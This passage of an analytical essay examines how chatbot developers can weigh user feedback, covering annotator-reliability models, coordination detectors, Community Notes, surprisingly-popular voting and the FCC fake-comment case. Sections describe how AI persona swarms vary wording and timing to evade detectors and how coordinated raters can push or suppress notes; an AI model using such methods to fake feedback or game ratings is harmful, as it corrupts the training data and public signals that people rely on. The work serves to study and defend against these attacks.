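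Paid spammers want to finish quickly, a motive ordinary chatbot users don't have when they rate answers, so the exact cut-off may not transfer to a chatbot. The filters failed because they treated unusual opinions as evidence of unreliability, and that problem does transfer.

### A separate answer for each group

A filter can make this mistake less often if it doesn't assume that everyone shares one right answer. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapted MACE by estimating a separate answer for each group of people. Each person either tries to answer honestly, in which case they give their group's answer, or doesn't try and picks an answer by habit:

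P(a person gives answer a) = θ × [a is their group's answer] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a).

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that the person tries, and ξ(a) is how often they choose *a* when they don't try. NUTMEG estimates the values that best fit all the labels together.

Suppose everyone tries 80 per cent of the time (θ = 0.8) and otherwise picks between two answers at random. Each person then gives their group's answer 90 per cent of the time. Four people from the majority call a chatbot's reply acceptable, and one person from a minority calls it demeaning. If all five share one right answer, as MACE assumes, the odds are 729 to 1 that the reply is acceptable, and the fifth person looks careless. If the two groups can differ, there is a 90 per cent chance that the minority's answer is "demeaning". A second minority member who agreed would raise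 this to almost 99 per cent.

Ivey and colleagues tested this with 150 simulated people, a fifth of them in the minority. As the two groups disagreed about more items, older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. When the share of careless answers rose from 0 to 25 per cent, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22 per cent. Its estimates of each person's reliability also correlated more strongly with the true values (0.81) than MACE's did (0.58).

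The size of the minority mattered more. When the minority made up 30 per cent of people, five labels per item were enough for 92 per cent accuracy. At 10 per cent, the method needed more than 15 labels per item to match that accuracy. With five randomly chosen people per item, about 59 per cent of items get no label from a group that makes up 10 per cent of people. For a group of 3 per cent, like the 30 objectors in 1,000, the figure is 86 per cent. The simplest remedy is to ask more members of the group to label items.

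On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels were better at predicting how different groups rated politeness, but there was no clear difference for offensiveness. The researchers think that people's ratings of offensiveness in that dataset varied for reasons unrelated to their demographic group.

NUTMEG relies on information about which group each person belongs to, and this information can be false. In the earlier example, 90 outsiders posed as members of a small religion alongside 30 real members. NUTMEG would probably treat the outsiders' answer as the religion's and the real members as careless. The method also assumes that each group has one answer, so it could dismiss a woman who objects to something that most other members of her community accept. Ivey and colleagues suggest forming groups from people's behaviour instead, but they didn't test this, and fake accounts that always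 agree would form a clearly defined group.

### Finding accounts that act together

All these methods assess users one at a time. Social media companies also look for groups of accounts that act together, because a campaign can spread its work across accounts that each look normal. In *Who's in the Gang?*, Weber and Neumann (2020) look for accounts that do similar things within a short period more often than chance would explain. Their method uses only interactions and other account data, so nobody has to read the posts.

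Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, measured how well such methods work. They collected tweets from ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states, and from four sets of legitimate accounts: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics who study security, and randomly chosen users. They linked two accounts if both posted the same text, hashtag, URL or mention, or retweeted the same post, within a minute of each other. They also linked accounts that retweeted each other at any time. A classifier then used the number and pattern of these links to predict whether each set of accounts was running a campaign.

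When the classifier had already seen earlier activity from the same campaigns, 98 per cent of its weekly flags were correct. On campaigns it had never seen, with about one campaign for every nine legitimate communities, it caught about 72 per cent, but only 28 per cent of its flags were correct. Using daily activity raised the share of correct flags to 45 per cent. One false alarm came in February 2019, when the State of the Union address set off a burst of tweets from members of Congress.

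The mistake is understandable, because Congress is an organised group with press officers. A patients' group would produce a similar burst if it asked its members to report an answer on the same evening. A chatbot developer would also have less information than Vargas and colleagues had, because a thumbs-down contains no hashtag, link or text.

Even a correct flag can be hard to interpret. Weber and Neumann note that sincere activists can spread a state's campaign without knowing it. A developer who removed these activists' feedback along with the campaign's would silence people expressing their real views.

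### Activists whom the platforms suspended

Platforms have suspended genuine activists during sweeps for fake or abusive accounts. In June 2019, just before the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, Twitter apologised for suspending critics of the Chinese government. Activists said hundreds of accounts were affected (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). Twitter said in a public post that its routine work against spam and "inauthentic behaviors" sometimes catches false positives, and that the Chinese government hadn't reported the accounts (CNN, 2019).

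B&T's *Twitter Slammed For Removing Anti-China Accounts On Eve Of Tiananmen Square Anniversary* quotes Twitter as saying that it challenged 8 to 10 million accounts a week for platform manipulation. If only one in 10,000 of those challenges were mistaken, that would still be 800 to 1,000 mistakes a week. Most of them would go unnoticed outside a politically sensitive week.

In September 2020, Facebook locked the accounts of more than 200 people who could post for environmental and Indigenous organisations, days before a planned protest against a pipeline through Wet'suwet'en land in Canada. "Our systems mistakenly removed these accounts and content," a spokesperson told the National Observer. The people affected had co-hosted an earlier online protest, according to Greenpeace. The notices they received cited copyright infringement, so Facebook's systems may have reacted to something other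 than coordination. Twitter didn't explain which signals caused its systems' errors either, so neither case gives an error rate for coordination detectors.

### When most flagged groups are genuine

A detector can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the groups it flags. Suppose a developer finds 1,000 groups of users who disagree with the majority, and 50 are manipulation campaigns. A detector catches 90 per cent of the campaigns and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 950 genuine groups. It flags 45 campaigns and 95 genuine groups, 140 in all, so about 68 per cent of its flags are wrong.

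If half of the clusters were campaigns, 90 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of clusters that are campaigns. With only 50 campaigns among the 1,000 clusters, the detector could reach 90 per cent only if it wrongly flagged no more than five of the 950 genuine clusters, or about 0.5 per cent.

The errors won't fall evenly either. If the detector looks for coordination, the genuine clusters it flags will mostly be organised ones. Suppose 200 of the 950 genuine clusters are organised and all 95 false flags are among them. Almost half of the organised genuine clusters would then lose their say.

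The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a group than when it does. Of the 860 clusters it doesn't flag, only five are campaigns. A developer could accept feedback from those 860 as usual and have people examine the 140 it flags. Vargas and colleagues intended their classifier to be used in this way, as evidence for human analysts.

A second test also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it has the same error rates, it will flag about 40 of the 45 campaigns and about 10 of the 95 genuine clusters, so roughly four in five of the clusters flagged by both tests will be campaigns. If both tests looked for bursts of similar messages, they would make many of the same mistakes, and the second would add little.

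### Language models posing as many people

A detector that looks for copied text or synchronised clicks fails when attackers vary their wording and timing. Language models can write a thousand complaints in different words, and software can send them at irregular times. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) of groups of AI-run personas that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, vary their tone and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision.

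They expect varied language and posting times to defeat detectors built for simpler bots. An attacker could also train the personas to reproduce the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. A developer estimating how much the campaign's accounts depended on each other would then find hundreds of apparently independent people.

The paper is mainly a forecast about social media and reports no test of such a swarm against a detector or a chatbot's feedback system. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated falsehoods written by language models as more human-like than falsehoods written by people. They also urge caution about the effects, noting that in Russia's human-run Twitter operation of 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But a feedback system could be easier to influence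 than voters, because the attacker only has to get ratings into the training data, not persuade anyone.

Language models give attackers little help with faking thumbs-ups, since a simple script can already do that. They help more with written complaints, because they can supply much of the knowledge of a community that attackers once needed to write a convincing fake objection. Honest people also use these tools. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a personal AI could help people take part in public life if they lack time or don't speak the language well. But a member of a small community who has a chatbot tidy up her complaint may sound more like a fake persona.

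The base rate could change too. Suppose the number of campaigns in the earlier example rises from 50 to 500, while the number of genuine clusters stays at 950. If the campaigns are also better disguised and the detector catches only 30 per cent of them, it would flag 150 campaigns and the same 95 genuine clusters. About 61 per cent of its flags would be correct, a higher share than before, but it would miss 350 campaigns.

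People may respond to manipulation by becoming suspicious of everyone. Schroeder and colleagues warn that accusers can discredit real users by calling them bots, as happened to some #keep4o protesters. The researchers want companies to tell people promptly when a system flags their account and to give them a way to contest the flag.

### Proof of personhood

If a developer can't recognise fake accounts by their behaviour, it can require proof that each account belongs to a different person before it counts their feedback. In a typical proof-of-personhood scheme, a trusted body checks that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, perhaps with an identity document or a biometric scan, and issues a digital credential. The developer then accepts one set of ratings per credential, which would cut the group of 130 accounts in the earlier example back to the 30 real objectors. Cryptography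 can let users prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing their names.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents. Biometric checks create privacy risks, and criminals can hijack an account after its owner has passed the check. Requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, checking them again from time to time, and charging small fees that would add up for someone with thousands of accounts.

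Requiring users to verify their identity would be especially hard on some of the minorities that a developer most needs to hear from. A refugee without papers may not be able to register, and a gay user in a country that punishes homosexuality may not dare to. A developer that counted only verified feedback would exclude their complaints, whatever aggregation rule it used. It could reduce the harm by using unverified complaints to find possible problems and verified ones to estimate how many people share them.

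Methods that judge users by their records have a similar problem with privacy, because they need to know which ratings came from the same person. Separating feedback from user IDs, as Anthropic does, would rule out these methods unless something else linked each person's ratings. A random code for each user could link the ratings without naming anyone, though a long enough list of ratings might still reveal who the person is.

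Proof of personhood also doesn't stop real people who lie, such as employees whose company has told them to flag accurate answers about its product recall.

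## Signs that a minority's moral claim is sound

A developer who has confirmed that thirty complaints come from thirty honest people still doesn't know whether they are right. John Newton was deeply religious when he traded in slaves but had no moral scruples about the trade until later in life, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Insincere people can also be right. During the Cold War, Soviet propagandists publicised segregation and lynching in the United States for their own purposes, and much of what they said was true.

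To judge whether a claim is sound, a developer must consider what people say as well as who they are. Five signs might help: reasons that survive questioning, recognition by affected people who hadn't heard the claim before, agreement between people who usually disagree, an answer that is more popular than people expect, and a judgement that adopting the claim makes people wiser.

### What "sound" can mean without moral facts

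For a moral realist, the five signs are evidence that a claim is true, while for an anti-realist they help predict what people would accept after correcting their mistakes by their own standards.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes one way to make such corrections in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014). She argues that people can improve their moral principles through "experiments in living", in which they live by a principle and see what problems it causes. She thinks these experiments are more likely to correct systematic bias when everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results. Her main case is the abolition of slavery and its aftermath in societies such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. An anti-realist can use this method because it compares principles with each other rather than with an independent moral fact.

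A drawback of this kind of soundness is that someone with cruel but consistent commitments might correct every factual error and still approve of cruelty. A realist can say this person is mistaken. An anti-realist can condemn the cruelty and refuse to build a chatbot that promotes it, but can't say the person has missed a fact.

### Reasons that survive questioning

A sound moral claim is more likely to hold up when the people making it are asked to explain it and apply it to similar cases, because unsound claims often depend on a factual mistake or on an exception that the claimants wouldn't allow anyone else. For example, if members of a small religion object when a chatbot calls their rituals "superstition", a developer can ask them what is wrong with the word and whether they would object to its use for another religion's rituals. If they would, their reason applies to other religions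 too, but if they would be happy to see the word used for a rival religion, they may just want special treatment.

One of the earliest protests against slavery in the American colonies argued from a similar case. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote to their fellow Quakers that Europeans at sea were terrified of being captured and sold into slavery in Turkey, and asked how enslaving Africans was any better. The argument holds up well, but the Quakers' higher meetings declined to act on it.

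Campaigners can fake this sign by preparing good answers, and a language model can now write them in minutes. A person can also consistently apply a false premise, such as that one group is less intelligent than another.

The test can miss a sound claim if the people making it can't yet explain it, as with sexual harassment before it had a name. A developer should therefore count a contradiction against a claim, but not clumsy wording. People may also disagree about which cases are alike. A slaveholder would have answered the Germantown protest by saying that the difference between Europeans and Africans mattered.

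### Recognition by people who hadn't heard the claim

If people affected by some conduct object to it before they have heard of the campaign against it, they can't have copied their objection from the campaigners. Each of their objections therefore adds more evidence for the claim than another signature on the campaign's petition would.

Suppose a campaign says that a chatbot uses a demeaning name for a small community. The developer finds 20 members who haven't heard of the campaign and shows each of them five answers, one of which contains the name. It asks which answer, if any, is demeaning. If every member picked an answer at random, about four would pick the one with the name. If 12 pick it, the developer can be fairly sure that something about it stands out to members, because random choices would produce 12 or more only about once in 10,000 tests.

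Some people may recognise the problem only after someone explains it. Their agreement is weaker evidence, because a persuasive explanation could convince people of an insult that isn't there. The developer could check by giving another set of members an equally persuasive explanation of why a harmless name is demeaning. If just as many of them agree, agreement in either case is weak evidence that the name is demeaning.

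A campaign could fake this sign by telling members what to say or by getting outsiders to pose as members. Faking it is harder if the developer chooses whom to ask and doesn't announce the test. The test can also miss real wrongs, because people may have got used to how others treat them and because animals and young children can't answer the question.

Enslaved people's resistance was some evidence against slavery long before there was an abolitionist movement. The historian Christopher Brown found that enslaved people periodically attacked slavery in many societies, but that there was no lasting moral campaign against it until the British movement of the 1700s, according to a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview. Their earlier resistance therefore didn't depend on such a campaign to tell them that something was wrong. It is imperfect evidence for abolition, however, because a person could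 object to being a slave without objecting to slavery in general.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

People on opposite sides of politics tend to have different biases, so when they agree, they are less likely to be making the same mistake. The social network X relies on this idea in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The notes are mostly about facts, but a developer could use the same method to rank moral complaints.

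Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm, which Meta also uses. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the overall average, and i(u) is how generous the user is compared with other raters. The user's viewpoint, f(u), and the note's viewpoint, f(n), are single numbers that the algorithm estimates from past ratings. They usually reflect political orientation. If a note shares a user's viewpoint, f(u) × f(n) is positive and explains why the user likes it. The note's own score, i(n), is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. X displays notes that score above about 0.40.

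Suppose μ is 0.17 and all the raters are equally generous, with i(u) at 0. Of 1,000 raters, 900 have a viewpoint of 0.5 and 100 have a viewpoint of −0.5. Leaving out the penalties that the real algorithm puts on large values, the scores are:

| Ratings from the 900 | Ratings from the 100 | Average rating | Note's score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful | All not helpful | 0.90 | 0.33 | No |
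| All not helpful | All helpful | 0.10 | 0.33 | No |
| All helpful | Half helpful, half not | 0.95 | 0.58 | Yes |
| All helpful | All helpful | 1.00 | 0.83 | Yes |

A note that pleases only the 900 gets the same score as one that pleases only the 100, so the larger side can't outvote a political minority.

It doesn't protect a minority that is spread across both sides. Suppose a note explains that a name is demeaning, and only 3 per cent of raters on each side recognise the problem. The average rating on each side is 0.03, so the note's score is 0.03 − 0.17, or −0.14. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X classifies notes scoring below −0.05 as not helpful, and people lose the right to write notes if at least three of their last five are classified this way. Someone who kept explaining an unfamiliar insult could lose that right quickly.

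### Delays and missing notes

Agreement on Community Notes is slow and rare. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 11.5 per cent of about 1.8 million notes reached agreement, and that published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Other researchers have reported average delays of about a day, but even that is long for a social media post. A 2025 review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cites a finding that only 13.5 per cent of helpful notes have appeared by a post's half-life, when it has received about half its total attention.

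Agreement can also disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2 per cent of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Notes about politics and health were among the most likely to lose it. Notes attracted many more ratings once they were displayed. Raters who shared the writer's views became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more negative, and the opponents' ratings played a substantial part in removing notes. Some of the earlier agreement may therefore have depended on who had happened to see the note.

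X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI systems write them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86 per cent since September 2025. Human raters still decide which notes X displays. But X lets an AI writer submit more notes if raters liked its earlier ones, which gives the AI writer's developer a reason to avoid subjects people rarely agree on.

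### Can an organised group fake agreement?

To fake agreement, a group needs accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with real rating data. They found that among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent over the display threshold. They tested only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards, so this is not the success rate an attacker could expect on X.

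Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X adopted a defence that came out of the study. X calculates a second score using only the ratings it has asked contributors to give, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Organisers can't choose whom X asks, so a campaign needs many more accounts to influence both scores. If X sampled 1 per cent of raters, a campaign would need about 100 times as many accounts.

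A group can hide a note just by preventing agreement on it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which coordinated raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes from one side while leaving the other side's notes alone. This took 5 to 20 per cent of raters, depending on how divided the honest raters were. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm typically failed to publish more than 40 per cent of helpful notes. These figures depend on how the researchers modelled people, but the simulated raters matched the algorithm's assumptions, which should have made its task easier.

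A few very active people can have a large influence without coordinating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes lost their helpful status. The most active raters were also more politically one-sided than the rest. The researchers didn't assess whether the lost notes were accurate, so the result shows that agreement on them was unstable but doesn't show whether it was wrong.

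Rewarding people for agreeing can also make agreement less informative. In September 2022, the platform began to give raters credit when their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and raters needed this credit to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes.

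The researchers interpret this as dissenters moving towards the majority to protect their standing. That is plausible, but Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 may also have changed who took part and how they behaved. The researchers propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable from their usual views, so that consistent dissenters can keep their influence. Like other scores based on a user's record, this would still favour people who rate often.

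### How agreement about slavery changed

For most of history, people who disagreed bitterly about religion and government could agree that slavery was acceptable, so agreement between opposing groups would have been a poor guide to whether it was. The Open University notes that a few early writers called for abolition, including Jean Bodin in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s, but moral and political philosophers mostly took slavery for granted. The first organised, principled critique in Britain came from John Woolman and his fellow Quakers. If Community Notes had existed in 1700, raters on every side would probably have marked a note against slavery as not helpful.

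By the end of the eighteenth century, the British campaign against slavery might have passed a test that required broad agreement. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how petitions reached Parliament from all over the country and a boycott of slave-grown sugar united people across social and religious divides. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. But the agreement came after years of campaigning, so an earlier test would have rejected the campaign before it could change anyone's mind.

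Before the campaign against slavery, agreement among religious groups was misleading because groups with different beliefs could still share an interest in slavery. Merchants of any church could profit from it and their customers could enjoy cheap sugar, while enslaved people had no say. A developer who uses agreement as a sign that a claim is sound should therefore choose groups with different stakes in the question, including the people affected, rather than groups that merely vote for different parties. This is close to Elizabeth Anderson's condition that everyone affected should take part.

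The 80,000 Hours summary concludes that if only one lasting campaign against slavery ever got started, abolition probably wasn't inevitable, and a sound moral claim might never win broad agreement. But one case can't show how often sound claims fail to win agreement. People also remember this case because the minority was right, and many other minorities failed to win agreement because they were wrong.

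### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Some methods can find a right answer that most people miss. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking people what they think the answer is and how many others they expect to give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people chose than the group predicted.

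Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 of them say yes and predict that 90 per cent of the group will say the same. The other 35 say no, know that the mistake is common, and predict that 75 per cent will say yes. The average prediction is about 85 per cent. Since only 65 per cent say yes, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method picks it.

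To see why this works, suppose 95 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent would say yes if it weren't. People know both figures but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict something in between. If it isn't, 65 per cent say yes, which is below the average prediction, so the right answer, "no", is surprisingly popular. If it is, 95 per cent say yes, which is above the average prediction, so the right answer, "yes", is surprisingly popular.

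The method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnoses and art prices, MIT News reported. Seung, quoted by PsyPost, calls it elitist because it searches for people with expert knowledge, but also democratic because no one has to decide in advance who those people are.

This makes the method attractive for finding moral insights held by a minority. Suppose 30 of 1,000 raters call an answer demeaning. The other 970 predict that 1 per cent of raters will do so, and the 30 predict 5 per cent. The actual figure is 3 per cent, which is higher than the average prediction of about 1.1 per cent, so the method selects the 30 raters' judgement.

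But it would also pick the answer given by 30 trolls. If nobody expected any objections, even one would be surprisingly popular. On questions like this, the method is far more sensitive to a small group than an average or a median is.

People can also manipulate the predictions. Suppose someone adds 30 accounts that call the answer acceptable but predict that everyone will call it demeaning. The average prediction rises to 4 per cent, while the actual share of objectors falls to 2.9 per cent, so the method now rejects the objection. Using the median prediction, which stays at 1 per cent, would stop this attack, but it wouldn't stop trolls from making false objections.

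The method's reasoning also requires a right answer that affects how people vote. Moral realists believe there is one, and anti-realists could use the answer people would give after informed reflection. Either way, more people must object when an objection is sound than when it isn't, so the method can't find a wrong so unfamiliar that nobody objects to it. A prejudice can also be surprisingly popular, because people who hide it lead others to underestimate how common it is. The developer can't discover this error by checking an answer key, as they could with a question about state capitals.

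### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman try to measure moral learning more directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Their method produces a moral graph, a network of values with arrows pointing towards those that people consider wiser. It works like this:

1. A participant reads a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice about an abortion.
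2. A language model interviews the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it answers. It tries to get past slogans to the value behind them, and writes a short description of that value.
3. Participants then read stories about people who move from one value to another in the same kind of situation, and say whether each person has become wiser.
4. If enough participants agree that the change made the person wiser, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values that the arrows favour most strongly rank highest.

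A value held by few people can therefore rank above a more popular one. Suppose 97 participants think a chatbot should be polite, while three think it should also avoid names that a community rejects. The second view will rank higher if most of the 97 agree, after reading the story, that someone who adopted it became wiser.

The researchers tested the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highly. For example, the values of women who had sought advice about abortion did well, although nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts.

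The results give some reason to think that people with opposing views would accept such a process. They don't show that the highest-ranked values were sound, because participants can consider a result fair and still share a mistake. The trial also didn't measure how well a group could manipulate the graph. Fake participants could describe invented values and then vote for the arrows that favoured those values.

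The stories are another weak point, since a good writer can make almost any change sound like growth. To test for this, a developer could show some participants the same story with the change reversed. If most people say the person became wiser in both versions, they are responding to the storytelling.

The method could miss a minority's insight in three ways. Like any small random sample, the 500 participants may include nobody from a very small group. If members take part, the interview may turn a specific demand, such as "stop using this name", into a vague value like respect, which everyone already accepts. Finally, the majority may not recognise the new value as wiser when it reads the story. In 1700, for example, many readers might not have thought a merchant who gave up the slave trade had become wiser.

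### Words that mislead

A campaign can also spread a misleading concept that honest people then use in their complaints. Philosophers call one form of this linguistic hijacking. Derek Anderson, in *Linguistic Hijacking* (2020), defines it as dominant groups taking over politically important words in ways that strengthen their dominance over marginalised groups. His main examples are "racist" and "racism". Someone might call it racist to point out that a company hires few Black people. If enough users learn to use the word this way, they may sincerely report accurate answers about discrimination as racist.

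A related idea is hermeneutical sabotage, in which people damage the concepts that others need to understand a marginalised group's experiences. They may distort concepts the group developed or introduce prejudiced new ones, and they can do this without meaning to. For example, "grooming" can mean preparing a child for sexual abuse, but some campaigners use it for teaching children that gay people exist. If a chatbot company offered "grooming" as a report category, it would receive both kinds of complaint under the same label. A model trained on those reports could learn to treat a story about a child with two fathers as a danger to children.

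A concept can also become less useful without anyone trying to weaken it. *Hermeneutical disarmament* (Morgan, 2024) describes how a change in a word's meaning can leave people less able to understand or communicate their experiences. If people begin to use "harassment" for any unwelcome message, someone who reports serious harassment may have to explain why it is serious.

It is hard to say who should decide whether a word is being misused. The people a concept was meant to help have a strong claim because they know the experiences it describes. But they may disagree with each other, and both sides of a dispute may say they are the marginalised ones. If the majority decided, a successful campaign could make its own misuse correct. Derek Anderson's account has a version of this problem because it draws on the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that the meaning of a person's words depends partly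 on other people. A campaign that changes whom speakers rely on for a word's meaning may change the meaning itself, and its supporters may then no longer be misusing the word. A developer could decide instead, but it may have a commercial interest in the answer and know little about the experiences involved.

A developer can avoid part of this dispute by asking people to describe the conduct without using the contested word. Carmita Wood's complaint about the Cornell professor would still hold, because his conduct was plainly wrong under any name. "The chatbot told a story about a child with two fathers" doesn't describe preparing a child for abuse. People may still disagree about whether the story is suitable for children, but the contested word will no longer make it sound as serious as abuse.

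This works less well when the wrong lies in a pattern. One demeaning joke may sound trivial on its own, but someone who hears it every week may need a word for the whole experience. The developer should then ask for descriptions of several incidents and check whether the word describes something the incidents have in common.

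## Letting a few people raise an issue without letting them decide it

Checking a complaint this carefully takes staff time, and a developer that receives millions of ratings can't do it for all of them. It needs one rule for choosing which complaints to examine and another for choosing what to change. The developer could look into a question that only a handful of people raise, but it wouldn't settle the question based on numbers alone, however many people complained.

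The developer opens a question once a few people, say ten, have reported the same problem. Staff then change the model only if the reasons and evidence support the change. A small group can therefore easily open a question, but it can't change the model by its reports alone. Another 10,000 people reporting the same problem strengthen the case only if they bring a new reason or new evidence.

The thresholds can differ because looking into a complaint costs much less than changing the model wrongly. It is worth opening a question if

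p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the complaint is sound, q is the chance that reviewers will recognise a sound complaint, L is the harm that ignoring it would do, and c is the cost of a review. Suppose p is 2 per cent, q is 50 per cent, L is $100,000 and c is $500. The expected benefit of a review is $1,000, twice its cost, so the developer should open the question even though the complaint is probably unsound. A developer that changed the model after every such complaint would be wrong 98 times in 100.

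Reviewers can also look for information that a rule using only ratings would not have, for example by questioning a small trusted sample of the people concerned.

### Wikipedia discussions

Any single editor can open a discussion about deleting a Wikipedia article, and the discussion normally lasts at least a week. Participants usually begin their comments with "keep" or "delete" in bold. Under Wikipedia's policy on consensus, the editor who closes the discussion should weigh the quality of the arguments in light of the site's rules rather than count votes. Suppose 20 people write "keep" because they like a band, and three report that they searched and found no independent coverage of it. The closer can delete the article, because Wikipedia's rules generally require such coverage. Anyone who thinks the closer misread the discussion can ask other editors to review the decision.

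Wikipedia also has a guideline on canvassing, its term for recruiting people to a discussion. Editors may tell others about a discussion if they do so openly, in neutral words, and without choosing people for their opinions. When a crowd arrives from another website, editors can post a notice that the discussion isn't a vote and label comments from accounts that have done little else on Wikipedia. Administrators can block people who use several accounts to fake support, and may treat newcomers who only echo one side as if they were that side's extra accounts.

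The closer can therefore ignore 50 recruited people who write only "keep". But if one of them finds two long newspaper profiles of the band, the closer can check the profiles and keep the article, no matter who recruited that person.

Numbers still have some influence, since a closer who rules against a large majority can expect a challenge. A bigger problem for minorities is that arguments count only if they fit the existing rules, and those rules depend on published sources. The women at Cornell would have had very little to cite in 1974.

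### Comments on American regulations

Federal agencies in the United States make a similar distinction when they write regulations. Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments, and issue a final rule with a detailed justification. Opponents can then sue, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency's reasoning is poor. The agency must respond to even a single comment if it is significant, which roughly means that it raises a point that would call for a change to the rule if it were correct.

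Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who handled public comments, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. In July 2026, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials also told it their legal duties are the same whatever the number of comments.

A consultation may draw very few people. Of ten proposed tax regulations GAO selected at random, four had received five comments or fewer. In July 2025 GAO's staff watched an IRS hearing on the taxation of cloud computing at which only two people spoke. Five officials took notes and asked questions. One speaker warned that the rule could affect real estate investment trusts, and a senior reviewer said this speaker's answers had been helpful. But the IRS doesn't record or transcribe its hearings, so a point made only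 by telephone could be lost before anyone has to answer it.

Agencies also have ways to handle mass campaigns. Interest groups gave their members templates for commenting on a proposed tax credit for clean hydrogen. That proposal has 29,989 comments posted online, and another, on digital assets, has 44,821. IRS officials told GAO that these numbers hadn't substantially delayed either regulation. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) points out that the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. This makes sense if the agency's job is to answer arguments, because it needs to answer each argument only once.

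### Millions of fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

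The broadband industry funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments to the FCC. They cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Another 9.3 million carried made-up names, and one student submitted more than 7.7 million of these, according to Longterm Wiki's *Fake Comments*, a copy of the Attorney General's report. Some of the real names came from stolen records, about 1.4 million according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*.

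An agency doesn't have to count the comments it receives, but the industry paid for them anyway. Arbel reports that its campaign was meant to give the FCC "volume and intellectual cover". Apparent public support could make the repeal easier to defend, even if it had no legal weight. The FCC repealed the rules that December, but it had proposed the repeal itself, so the fake comments may not have changed the result.

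The Attorney General published these findings more than three years after the repeal. She didn't find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, though the firms they hired had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier noted that investigators could detect the fraud because it was fairly crude. They warned that AI would make it possible to produce huge numbers of comments that seemed genuine.

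### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

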